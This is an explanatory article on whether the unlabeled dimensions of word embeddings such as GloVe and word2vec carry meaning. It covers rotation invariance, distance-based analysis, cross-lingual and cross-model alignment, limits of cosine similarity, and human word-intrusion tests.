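# Reading meaning from word embeddings whose dimensions have no labels

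## What a word embedding is and why its axes have no labels

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a vector, which is a list of numbers, often 300 of them. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, using only which words appear near which others and how often. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "horse" ends up nearer to "donkey" than to "parliament". Engineers first used embeddings as input for search, parsing and question answering. Social scientists have since used them as evidence about language and culture.

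Each word is then a point in a space with 300 axes, one for each number in its list. The axes of a learned embedding have positions in the list but no names, because nobody decided what axis 47, for example, should record. A person making a table of animals by hand would instead choose named axes, such as size or danger. How much a reader can still learn from the unnamed axes depends on how the training works.

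### From counts to vectors

The methods word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) made word embeddings popular. Large language models have since replaced them for most uses, but both are simple enough to analyse with pen and paper.

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts by counting how often each word occurs within ten words of each other word, giving distant neighbours less weight. In the paper's example, from a corpus of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. The ratio is 1.36 for "water", which goes with both, and 0.96 for "fashion", which goes with neither. The counts already capture the difference between ice and steam, and the vectors are trained to reproduce it in less space.

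Every word gets two vectors: w for its role as the word under study, and c for its role as context, meaning as a neighbour of other words. GloVe combines a word vector with a context vector by the dot product: multiply the two first numbers, multiply the two second numbers, and so on down the list, then add up the results. For example, (2, 1)·(3, −1) = 6 − 1 = 5. Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them until, as nearly as possible,

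w·c + b + b′ = log X

where X is the count for the pair, and b and b′ are one extra number for each word, which absorb the fact that some words are common everywhere. Training minimises the squared error of this equation over all pairs. Pairs that never occur get no weight, and the weight rises with the count until it levels off at 100.

The usual version of word2vec uses negative sampling, a shortcut that comes from *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). The program moves through the text without building a table of counts, and for each real pair of neighbours it draws k random words as false neighbours. The model assigns each pair a probability σ(w·c) of being real, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Training maximises the logarithm of the probability of getting every pair right, which pushes w·c up for the real pair and down for the false ones.

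In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure is aiming at. Take one word and one context word and write x for their dot product. Suppose the pair occurs m times in the text, and the random draws produce it n times on average. The pair then contributes m log σ(x) + n log σ(−x) to the total. At the best x the derivative is zero, which gives m σ(−x) = n σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, the answer is x = log(m/n). Putting in the expected number of random draws turns this into

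w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would if they were scattered through the text independently. Linguists used PMI to measure word association long before word2vec.

So GloVe and word2vec both factorise a table, which means that they approximate one large table as the product of two thin ones. The large table holds log counts for GloVe and shifted PMI values for word2vec. Levy and Goldberg's corpus, English Wikipedia, gave them a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which makes a table of about 36 billion cells. With 500 numbers in each word vector and each context vector, the two thin tables hold about 190 million numbers in total. Their product cannot match every cell of the large table, and where fitting frequent pairs conflicts with fitting rare ones, word2vec's loss favours the frequent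 pairs.

### Rows with labels, columns without

Each row of the enormous table is labeled with a word and each column with a context word, so anyone can look up what the number in row "tiger", column "attack" stands for. Some older embeddings kept this layout, including the Hyperspace Analogue to Language, a 1996 model whose columns are words. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Şenel, Utlu and colleagues, 2017) contrasts it on this point with later embeddings, whose individual dimensions most researchers regard as uninterpretable.

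Factorising keeps the row labels but drops the column labels. The "tiger" row of the thin table is still about tigers, but the 300 columns are new, and there are 300 of them only because someone chose that width. The algebra gives no reason to think that each column has a definite meaning that a reader could work out and use as its label.

### Why every rotation fits the text equally well

Three more definitions are necessary. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposed. The *projection* of a word onto a direction is the dot product of its vector with an arrow of length 1 pointing that way, and it measures how far along that direction the word lies. A *rotation* turns all vectors together about the origin.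 It changes their coordinates but no length, distance or angle. (Mirror reflections have the same property, and everything below about rotations holds for them too.)

Write R for the matrix that carries out a rotation. Its defining property is that RᵀR is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. Now rotate all the word vectors and all the context vectors by the same R. For any pair,

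(Rw)·(Rc) = wᵀRᵀRc = wᵀc = w·c

Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product the same. In both GloVe and word2vec, the vectors enter the loss only through these dot products, so the rotated embedding fits the text exactly as well as the original, and more text would not distinguish the two. Each number in a rotated vector is a weighted sum of up to 300 numbers from the original vector, so if axis 47 stood for something before the rotation, it generally no longer does.

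Statisticians faced this problem long before word embeddings, in factor analysis, a method that explains many test scores by a few hidden factors. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) draws this parallel and calls any interpretation of individual axes fragile unless something besides the fit to the data fixes the rotation.

### Four animals

A two-dimensional example shows all of this. Suppose four animals have vectors whose first number is size and whose second is danger, and the context word "attack" has the vector (0.5, 1). The middle column of the table shows the vectors after the rotation (x, y) → (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y), a turn of about 53 degrees. The last column shows them after a different transformation, discussed below.

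| | (size, danger) | after the rotation | danger tripled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mouse | (−2, −1) | (−0.4, −2.2) | (−2, −3) |
| horse | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0.2) | (1, −3) |
| tiger | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (1, 6) |
| elephant | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | (2, 0) |
| context word "attack" | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.33) |

Before the rotation, tiger·attack = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. Afterwards the coordinates are different, but the product is again 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. Horse·attack is −0.5 both times. If these were word2vec vectors with k = 1, both tables would predict that "tiger" occurs near "attack" about twelve times as often as chance (e^2.5), and "horse" about 0.6 times as often. The rotation also preserves distances, so horse and tiger are 3 apart in both tables.

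Each new axis mixes size and danger. The first is 0.6 times size minus 0.8 times danger, and it runs from tiger through mouse and elephant to horse, which has no obvious name as an order. The second runs from mouse through horse and elephant to tiger. A reader hoping to find a meaning might well call it "formidable", and the name would fit all four animals, even though the axis came from an arbitrary rotation.

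The rotated table still contains both properties. The size direction, originally (1, 0), has rotated with the animals and is now (0.6, 0.8). Projecting the rotated animals onto it gives −2 for the mouse, 1 for the horse, 1 for the tiger and 2 for the elephant, which are their original sizes. Projecting them onto (−0.8, 0.6) recovers danger in the same way. Neither property has its own column any more, so a person has to know a property's direction to read it from the table.

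### The wider freedom, which does change angles

Rotations are not the only changes that the loss ignores. Let A be any invertible matrix, that is, any linear transformation that can be undone. It may stretch the space along some directions and shear it along others. Transform the word vectors by A and the context vectors by the inverse of its transpose, A⁻ᵀ. Then

(Aw)·(A⁻ᵀc) = wᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀc = w·c

and the fit is again unchanged. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, set this out for word2vec, GloVe and the older latent semantic analysis. With 300 axes, A has 90,000 free entries, and rotations account for only 44,850 of these degrees of freedom.

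This is more serious than the rotation problem, because stretching changes the relations among words. In the last column of the table, every animal's danger value has tripled and the second number of "attack" has shrunk to a third. The products with "attack" are still 2.5 for the tiger and −0.5 for the horse. But the cosine similarity between horse and mouse has risen from −0.32 to 0.61, while that between horse and elephant has fallen from 0.71 to 0.32, so the horse's nearest neighbour is now the mouse instead of the elephant. *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification* (Mu, Yang and Zheng, 2018) gives a similar example in which two words at right angles end up about seven degrees apart with no change in the loss.

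Carrington and colleagues measured how much this could matter. They applied 1,000 random transformations of this kind to standard 300-number GloVe vectors and compared the resulting cosine similarities with human judgements on WordSim-353, a list of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The scores varied widely. They then searched for the stretch of each axis that would give the best score, which raised the rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.70 to 0.80 for word2vec and from 0.60 to 0.68 for GloVe. Because they tuned 300 stretching factors on the same few hundred pairs used for scoring, the gain isn't evidence of a better embedding, as they themselves warn. It does show how much cosines can differ between solutions that the training objective scores equally.

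A complication specific to GloVe is that Pennington and colleagues release the sum of each word's two vectors, w + c, because it performs slightly better than either vector alone. The sum rotates when both vectors rotate, but it changes in a more complicated way when A stretches one and shrinks the other. Stretching the released vectors therefore only roughly approximates moving between equally good solutions.

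### What narrows the choice in practice

In the random-transformation test, the untransformed GloVe vectors scored near the top of the range, so of all the solutions that the 90,000 degrees of freedom allow, training does not simply arrive at a random one. If it did, cosine similarities between words would be of very little use.

Regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss, can narrow the set of equally good solutions. Here the penalty is on the squared lengths of all the vectors. Stretching the word vectors along some axis by a factor s shrinks the context vectors by the same factor, so one part of the penalty grows with s² while the other falls with 1/s², and their sum is smallest at a single value of s. Mu and colleagues added this penalty to the standard word2vec loss, which has none, and proved that if neither table of vectors is degenerate, the only transformations that lead from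 one best solution to another are rotations and reflections.

Even without a penalty, the starting values of the vectors can partly rule out stretches. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) studies models whose loss depends only on a product UVᵀ, as it does for word embeddings. In the limit of very small training steps, the difference UᵀU − VᵀV never changes, a result that goes back to 2018. If word and context vectors both start close to zero, this difference also starts close to zero and stays there, so the two sets of vectors keep nearly the same spread in every direction. Rotations preserve this balance, but a stretch would upset it. Real training takes finite steps, so the balance is approximate, but it gives a reason why the angles in a trained embedding are less arbitrary than the algebra alone suggests.

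Neither the penalty nor the balance determines the rotation. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* when they tried to put error bars on embeddings. Reversing every vector gives an equally good embedding, so the average of any coordinate over all the good solutions is zero. They make the solution unique by holding as many context vectors fixed as there are axes. In principle, this could label the axes. If the fixed vectors were (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, each coordinate of a word would be its dot product with one chosen context word. But the labels and the angles between words would both depend on which context words somebody chose. Yrjänäinen and colleagues fix the vectors at values from an earlier training run, which keeps that run's arbitrary orientation.

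In an ordinary run, the random starting values and the rule for updating them determine the orientation. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, which word2vec uses, rotating the starting values rotates everything that follows in the same way. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) contains a short proof. This update rule therefore doesn't favour any particular axes, and a different random start can place the same content along different axes.

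The loss alone cannot show that GloVe's axes are nothing special, because the rule used to train it may favour some orientations over others. GloVe uses AdaGrad, which gives each coordinate its own step size, and DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) point out in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* that such rules depend on the choice of axes. Singh found a large effect for Adam, a close relative of AdaGrad. Two copies of a small language model that began as the same function, and differed only by a hidden rotation, finished training with attention weights 56% apart. Even a favoured orientation would not give the axes labels, because rules of this type treat all coordinates alike. Shuffling the columns or flipping their signs at the start shuffles or flips them at the end, so whatever axis 47 holds could as easily have landed on axis 212 with the opposite sign.

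A particular axis has a label only if someone assigns it one. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) did this in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* by adding a term to GloVe's loss. They assigned each axis a group of related words from Roget's Thesaurus, and the term rewards large values for those words on that axis. With this term, rotating the embedding raises the loss because it moves the groups off their axes.

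The problem persists in newer models. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analyse an idealised version of next-word prediction, the task that trains large language models. In their analysis, the statistics of the text determine the word vectors except for one factor, a rotation-like matrix.

### Three different questions about meaning

People who ask whether an embedding's dimensions "mean anything" may be asking one of three questions, and the algebra has different implications for each.

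Column 47 of an embedding might, as it stands, sort words by some property a person would recognise. The rotation argument doesn't rule this out, but it shows that nothing guarantees it. The hand-made animal table, with its columns for size and danger, is itself one of the equally good rotations, and a training run could in principle produce that table or one close to it. We can only find out by testing the actual columns.

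A direction can have a meaning even when no single axis does. A direction is any straight line through the space, and it usually mixes many axes. In the rotated animal table, no column is size, but the direction (0.6, 0.8) still captures size exactly. Rotation cannot destroy such a direction, so unlabelled axes are not evidence against it. Meaningful directions are hard to identify because there are too many directions to choose from. In a space with 300 axes, any 300 words whose vectors are linearly independent can be put into any order, even alphabetical, by choosing a suitable direction. So the fact that a direction sorts the words used to find it doesn't show that it means anything. Researchers usually build a scale from opposite words, such as small and large, and then test it on other words.

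The relations among words are the distances and angles between them. For instance, the horse is nearer to the elephant than to the mouse. Rotation doesn't change these relations, so they can be interpreted without labels on the axes. Stretching does change them, so any trust in them depends on the penalties and starting values that limit the stretching. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) recommends interpreting structural relationships and not the coordinate values. That is sound advice as long as "relationships" covers more than the distance between two words. The rotated tiger and horse are 3 apart, and they differ only in danger because they are the same size. The distance alone doesn't show this, since it would also be 3 if they differed by the same amount only in size.

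## Reading meaning from distances alone

One way to avoid the unnamed axes is to ignore the coordinates and look only at how words lie relative to one another. Take the dot product of every pair of words and put the results in a table. For the four animals it looks like this:

| | mouse | horse | tiger | elephant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mouse | 5 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| horse | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
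| tiger | −4 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| elephant | −4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both the rows and the columns now have names. Rotation preserves dot products, so it doesn't change the table. The table also gives every length, distance and cosine. The diagonal holds the squared lengths, and the squared distance between two words is u·u + v·v − 2u·v. For horse and tiger that is 2 + 5 + 2 = 9, so they are 3 apart, as before.

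### The table fixes the whole arrangement

Someone with only this table can work out coordinates for the animals. The elephant has length 2, so we can place it at (2, 0). The horse's dot product with the elephant is 2, so the horse's first number is 1. Its squared length is 2, so its second number is 1 or −1, and we can choose −1. The tiger's first number must also be 1, and its dot product of −1 with the horse makes its second number 2. The same two steps give (−2, −1) for the mouse.

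These are the original coordinates only because of two free choices, pointing the elephant along the first axis and picking −1 over 1. Other choices would have produced a rotated or mirrored copy. The procedure is the same with 300 axes, but settling all the free choices takes up to 300 words. Two sets of vectors with the same table of dot products can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or both, so the table determines everything about the arrangement except its orientation.

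### Neighbours and clusters

A table of the distances between every pair of 200,000 words has 40 billion cells, so people look at summaries of it. The simplest is a list of the words nearest to a given word. Another is a set of clusters, often found with k-means, which starts with k centres, assigns each word to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats until little changes. Neither method uses the axes. A reader who finds "robin", "sparrow" and "finch" in one cluster can label it "birds", but the label comes from the reader's knowledge of those words.

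Neighbour lists have known distortions. Conneau, Lample and colleagues explain in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) that in spaces with many dimensions, some words, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others, while some words are not among the nearest neighbours of any. Similarity scores also vary with word frequency. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression on 2,710 pairs of uses of a word with the same meaning, using a model that gives each occurrence its own vector. Cosine similarity fell by about 0.01 with every doubling of the word's frequency. At that rate, two uses of a word would score about 0.1 lower than two uses of a word a thousand times rarer, even if the meanings matched equally well.

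### Comparing a table of distances with human judgement

Human ratings of word pairs, such as those in WordSim-353, provide a direct test of the distances. *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings* (2023) uses a larger set, in which people rated pairs within eight categories, including birds, vehicles and professions, each containing 20 to 30 words. Averaging the ratings gives a similarity table for each category, which can be compared with one computed from GloVe vectors.

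Representational similarity analysis compares two such tables. Neuroscientists developed it because brain recordings pose the same problem as embeddings. Researchers don't know which measuring point in one person's brain corresponds to which point in another's, or to which unit of a computer model. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe three steps: recording a pattern of activity for each item, computing the dissimilarity of every pair of items, and correlating the resulting table with a second table for the same items, often by rank. To check whether the correlation could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the item names in one table many times and count how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one. An ordinary significance test would report significant results too often because the cells are not independent. With 40 words,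 for example, each word affects 39 of the 780 pairs.

A popular measure of dissimilarity is one minus the Pearson correlation between two patterns. For embeddings, this measure depends slightly on the axes, because Pearson's formula first subtracts each vector's average coordinate, and rotation changes that average. Rotation doesn't change the cosine between two vectors, so cosine avoids this problem.

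Iaia, Choksi and colleagues applied the method to 40 German nouns in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025). Forty participants saw three nouns at a time and picked the odd one out, together covering each of the 9,880 possible triplets once. Each pair of nouns occurs in 38 triplets, and its similarity is the share of those in which the participant picked the third noun. The rank correlation with the embedding's distances was 0.53 for word2vec and 0.51 for fastText, a successor of word2vec that also uses parts of words. It was between 0.14 and 0.37 for the input vectors of three older transformer models.

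These figures don't show what people and embeddings agree about. Iaia and colleagues suspected it was concreteness, meaning how closely a word relates to something the senses can perceive. They used linear regression to predict the word vectors from concreteness scores, subtracted the prediction, and repeated the comparison with what was left. The correlation fell by 21% on average and by 26% for word2vec. Removing word frequency, length or similarity of spelling lowered it by less than 8%. But their choice of nouns favours this result. All 40 came from the cluster in which concreteness varied most, and the researchers deliberately included eight clearly concrete and eight clearly abstract nouns. With other nouns, another property might have mattered more. They also needed scores on a named scale to explain the match, though they had found it without such scores.

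### Matching two spaces with a dictionary

When two spaces contain the same items, one can also look for the rotation that lays one space on top of the other. Suppose a dictionary gives n word pairs, with vectors x₁ to xₙ in English and y₁ to yₙ in Spanish. The orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Peter Schönemann solved in 1966, is to find the rotation R that minimises the total of |Rxᵢ − yᵢ|². Each term expands to

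|xᵢ|² + |yᵢ|² − 2(Rxᵢ)·yᵢ

Rotation doesn't affect the lengths, so the task is to make the sum of the dot products (Rxᵢ)·yᵢ as large as possible. Put the English vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X and the Spanish ones as the columns of Y. Singular value decomposition, a standard computation, splits YXᵀ into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ only stretches along the axes, by amounts σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The sum then equals σ₁z₁ + σ₂z₂ + …, where the z's are the diagonal entries of the rotation VᵀRᵀU. No entry of a rotation matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when all the z's are 1, which happens when

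R = UVᵀ

The method keeps the two rotations and discards the stretch. It translates a new English word by rotating its vector and finding the Spanish word with the nearest vector.

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues used 5,000 word pairs to fit an unrestricted linear map between languages. In 2015 Xing and colleagues found that restricting the map to rotations gave better translations. The restriction also makes a good result more informative, because a rotation preserves all distances among the English words and so cannot produce a match by distorting them.

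### Matching without a dictionary

Distances alone can sometimes show which animal each unknown word names. A second table might list the same four animals with rotated coordinates and names in an unknown language. In the first table, the horse is 3 away from both the mouse and the tiger, and no other animal has two others at equal distances. The point with that property in the second table must therefore be the horse. The point closest to it is the elephant, and of the remaining two, the tiger is nearer the elephant. This method fails if the arrangement is symmetrical. For example, four animals at the corners of a square could be matched in eight equally good ways.

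Real vocabularies are too large and too inexact for such reasoning by hand. Conneau and colleagues used adversarial training, in which two models train against each other. One is a matrix R, held close to a rotation, that maps English vectors into the Spanish space. The other is a small neural network, the discriminator, that learns to tell the mapped English vectors from the original Spanish ones, while R is adjusted to make it fail. Once the two clouds of points overlap, pairs of frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours serve as a dictionary, and the Procrustes method uses it to compute a better rotation.

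To correct for hubs, they replaced cosine with

2cos(Rx, y) − r(Rx) − r(y)

where r is a word's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A hub is close to many words, so its r is high and its score drops. With a dictionary of 5,000 words, this raised the share of correct English–Spanish translations from 77.4% to 81.4%.

The table gives the percentage of English test words whose top-ranked translation was correct. The figures for the first five languages are from Conneau and colleagues, who took their known pairs from the 5,000-word dictionary. The other four are from *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018), which used words spelled identically in both languages as known pairs.

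| English to | starting from known pairs | starting from none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| French | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| German | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Russian | 51.7 | 44.0 |
| Chinese | 42.7 | 32.5 |
| Hungarian | 46.6 | 45.1 |
| Greek | 43.0 | 0.1 |
| Finnish | 28.0 | 0.1 |
| Estonian | 31.5 | 0.0 |

For Spanish, French and German, the dictionary does not improve the results. Since each test word had 200,000 candidates, even the 32.5% for Chinese is far above chance.

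The zeros are harder to interpret because the search method caused part of the failure. Identically spelled words led to a usable rotation for Finnish, so one existed and the adversarial search had missed it. About one run in ten did find a reasonable match for Finnish, Estonian or Greek. *Density Matching for Bilingual Word Embedding* (2019) also reports better results on languages with many word forms, using a different search.

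Part of the problem is that the spaces are not exact copies of each other. Søgaard and colleagues drew ten samples of frequent English nouns and linked each noun to its nearest neighbour. The Spanish translations had the same pattern of links in only one sample. English–Spanish accuracy fell close to zero when the two sets of vectors came from different kinds of text, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents. It fell from 81.9% to 0.0% when the English vectors came from skip-gram, the version of word2vec that predicts surrounding words from a word, and the Spanish ones came from CBOW, the version that predicts a word from its surrounding words. *IsoVec* (2022) also describes the assumption of a shared shape as substantially weaker when languages and subject areas differ.

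The choice of text matters even when the languages stay the same. When Conneau and colleagues switched from CBOW vectors trained on web pages to fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia, English–Italian accuracy with a dictionary rose from 44.9% to 63.7%. They attribute most of the gain to the text. Wikipedia's articles cover much the same subjects in both languages, so words and their translations appear in similar contexts.

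### Translating between models with no paired texts

Text embedding models assign one vector to a whole passage rather than to a single word. Matching text embeddings from two models without paired examples is harder than matching word embeddings, because the two spaces share no closed vocabulary. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless built a translator, vec2vec, from two sets of unpaired vectors. Each set came from a different model and a different million passages, so no passage had a vector in both.

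The translator is a neural network that maps vectors from either model into a common space and from there into either model's space. Training combines four terms:

- An adversarial term, as in word translation, pushes translated vectors to be indistinguishable from real ones. It applies both in the common space and in the output.
- A reconstruction term penalises any change when a vector goes into the common space and back to its own model.
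- A cycle term penalises any change when a vector goes to the other model's space and back.
- A dot-product term keeps the relations between pairs of translated vectors consistent with those in the target space.

The discriminators maximise the adversarial term, and the translator minimises the weighted sum of all four terms. The other three are necessary because a scrambled translation could also produce a cloud of vectors with the right shape. In a test on one model pair, the translator placed the correct vector first 91% of the time, but it almost never did so without the dot-product term or without the cycle term.

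The main experiment tested translation in all 20 directions between five models with 109 to 278 million parameters (GTR, GTE, E5, Stella and Granite). Among 8,192 real vectors in the target space, the correct one was nearest to the translated vector in 82% to 100% of cases.

Six of the 20 directions, those between GTE, E5 and Stella, are no evidence for the method because their untranslated vectors already match 99% to 100% of the time. All three models build on the same older model, BERT, and probably inherited its axes along with its weights. The important results are from the other 14 directions, which connect models with different foundations. Untranslated vectors do no better than chance there, while vec2vec scored between 82% and 100%.

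The average cosine between translated and true vectors is a poorer guide, because it can be high even for bad translations when all of a model's vectors point in roughly the same direction. It ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 in the 14 directions. (The paper's introduction mentions 0.96, but the highest value in the main results is 0.92, for two models built on BERT.) Optimal transport, a rival method, reached 0.85 from Granite to GTE but almost never ranked the right vector first.

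Jha and colleagues also report where the method failed:

- Training was unstable. Between models with different foundations, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the allotted time, and the published scores come from the best of several runs.
- On medical records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia-based training passages, accuracy between models with different foundations was between 1% and 60%.
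- Translation into CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, put the right vector first in 0% to 35% of cases, and translation out of it in 0% to 72%.
- With 10,000 vectors from one of the models instead of a million, accuracy was about 1%. With 50,000 it was 81%.

By comparing the translated vectors with the vectors of topic names or disease descriptions, the researchers could often infer what a tweet was about and sometimes what condition a patient record mentioned. They also generated approximate texts from the translated vectors of 50 company emails, then used a language model to judge whether each text revealed anything about the original, such as a name, a date or a financial matter. For some model pairs, up to 80% did. This figure counts any leaked information, so it doesn't mean that most of the emails could be read. Still, someone who steals a database of vectors can learn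 about the original texts without having the model that made the vectors.

### A simpler version that is nearly a rotation

The translator in vec2vec can bend the space, so its success doesn't show that two models differ mainly by a rotation. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, tested this with a linear map. The procedure first subtracts each model's average vector and scales all vectors to length 1. It then works much like the matching of the animals:

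1. Find 20 clusters in each space with k-means and compute the cosine between every two cluster centres. This gives one 20 × 20 table per space.
2. Look for the pairing of clusters that makes the two tables agree best. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, so a program starts from a random one, improves it by swapping, and keeps the best of 30 attempts.
3. Describe every text by its cosines with the 20 centres. These descriptions are comparable between the spaces, because the centres now correspond. Repeating the clustering and pairing 30 times and combining the descriptions dilutes the effect of bad pairings.
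4. Match each text with the average of the 50 texts in the other space whose descriptions are most similar, and compute a rotation by Procrustes.
5. Apply the rotation, find new neighbours, compute a new rotation, and repeat, averaging each result with the previous one.

The average of several rotations is not exactly a rotation, but the final map stays close to one. It ranked the right vector first in 96% to 100% of cases in all 20 directions. The method needed 60,000 texts in total and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics card. For GTE and GTR, the method sometimes reached a worse solution with about 90% accuracy, but using 30 clusters made this less common. So for these five models, on text of the same kind, the difference between two spaces is close to a shift and a rotation.

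Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, searched directly for the rotation that makes two clouds of points overlap. On a pair of simple image classifiers, this was almost as accurate as using 1,024 known pairs (96.6% against 96.8%). On fastText word vectors, the method often still needed a few known word pairs. The researchers suggest that it works better on spaces with less symmetry.

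### Where the names come from

These results show that separately trained spaces share structure that a program can find without anyone naming an axis. But none of the methods produces a name. The foreign animal could be identified as a horse only because its match in the first table was already labeled "horse". Jha and colleagues could infer a tweet's topic because they could run the second model on the topic's name. If neither space had come with known words or texts, the same matching would have paired point 5,012 in one with point 88,310 in the other and left both unidentified.

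A rotation R that aligns an English embedding with a Spanish one can transfer direction labels from one to the other. If a person knows which direction represents size in the English embedding, multiplying that direction by R gives a candidate for the size direction in the Spanish one.

Researchers still debate why the structure is shared. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models converge because they all model the same world, an idea called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A more modest explanation is that they learned from similar text. The five models in the main test all learned from large amounts of ordinary text, so their agreement fits both explanations. The weak results with CLIP, medical records and mismatched corpora suggest at least that "universal" is too strong a word for the findings so far. A test on something other than text would help, and *Platonic Representations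 in the Human Brain* (2026) examines whether people's brain activity can be matched without paired examples.

### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Everything above relies on distances and angles, and training doesn't always determine those. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, press this objection with a model of the kind used for recommendations. X is a table of users and the items they chose, and the model approximates it by XABᵀ, where each row of B is the vector of an item. One common training objective is to minimise

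‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ, so this model allows the same kind of stretching as word2vec and GloVe, and with it the cosines between items can change.

If the vectors have as many numbers as there are items, one choice of scaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero, while another gives quite different similarities, even though the model's predictions are the same. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, with 50 numbers per vector, and found that reasonable choices of scaling gave very different results for which items were alike.

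The objection applies when the loss depends only on a product and nothing else in training fixes the scale. Replacing the penalty by λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²) makes the cosines unique, much as the penalty of Mu and colleagues does for word2vec. Another remedy is to train on cosine itself, as with E5 and GTE. A third is to compare rows of the reconstructed table instead of the vectors. For word2vec, this means describing each word by its dot products with all context words, which don't change when the dimensions are stretched. The method requires the context vectors, but GloVe's released files contain only the sums of word and context vectors.

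Standard word2vec has no such safeguard in its loss, but the matching experiments suggest that its cosines are not arbitrary in practice. If they were, a rotation could hardly match separately trained English and Spanish vectors for four words in five. Runs of the same algorithm on similar text evidently produce similar angles. Different algorithms may not, since the attempt to match skip-gram with CBOW failed.

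Reproducible cosines can still be poor measures of a particular property, because cosine gives every axis the same weight. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested how well text embeddings capture the relations between physical measurements. Cosine similarity's average rank agreement with the correct answers was 0.33 (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect). A regression that learned a separate weight for the difference on each axis reached 0.36 on pairs it had not seen. For one model, E5-large-v2, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.48, so its vectors contained information about measurement that cosine captured poorly. Recovering that information required labelled examples and the values on individual axes.

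## Testing whether the given axes mean anything

Column 47 of an embedding could record a property that people would recognise, although the rotation argument gives no reason to expect it. The simplest check is to sort all the words by their values in that column and read the ones at the top, but this is too lenient because people find themes easily. In the animal example, "formidable" seemed to fit an axis that came from an arbitrary rotation. In a stricter test, people give an answer that can turn out to be wrong.

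### The word intrusion test

Chang and colleagues introduced such a test in 2009 for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a text collection into themes. For an embedding, the word intrusion test has four steps:

1. Choose an axis and sort all words by their values on it.
2. Take the four words with the highest values.
3. Add an intruder, which is a random word from the bottom half of this axis that ranks in the top 10% on some other axis.
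4. Shuffle the five words and ask people which one doesn't belong.

The top-10% rule excludes words so rare or odd that they would stand out in any group. Someone guessing at random finds the intruder 20% of the time, so a set of axes shows meaning only if people find the intruder more often than that.

Some researchers use five top words, which lowers the chance level to 17%. In *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016) give an example from an embedding they trained to be easier to read: "poisson", "parametric", "markov", "bayesian", "stochastic" and "jodel". The first five are statistics terms, and Jodel is an aircraft company.

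### How raw axes score with human judges

In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) ran the test on standard 300-axis GloVe and word2vec vectors for 17,000 frequent words. For each set of vectors, they compared the raw axes with two methods, the older SPOWV and their own SPINE, that describe each word with a few of 1,000 learned features. Each of the six conditions had 300 questions, one for every raw axis or for each of 300 randomly chosen features. Three paid online workers answered every question. The majority answer counted, and when all three workers disagreed, the researchers picked one of their answers at random.

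| | intruder found | at least two workers agreed | all three agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, raw axes | 22.97% | 76% | 22% |
| GloVe, SPOWV features | 28.18% | 74% | 21% |
| GloVe, SPINE features | 68.35% | 83% | 47% |
| word2vec, raw axes | 26.08% | 77% | 18% |
| word2vec, SPOWV features | 41.75% | 79% | 28% |
| word2vec, SPINE features | 74.83% | 91% | 48% |

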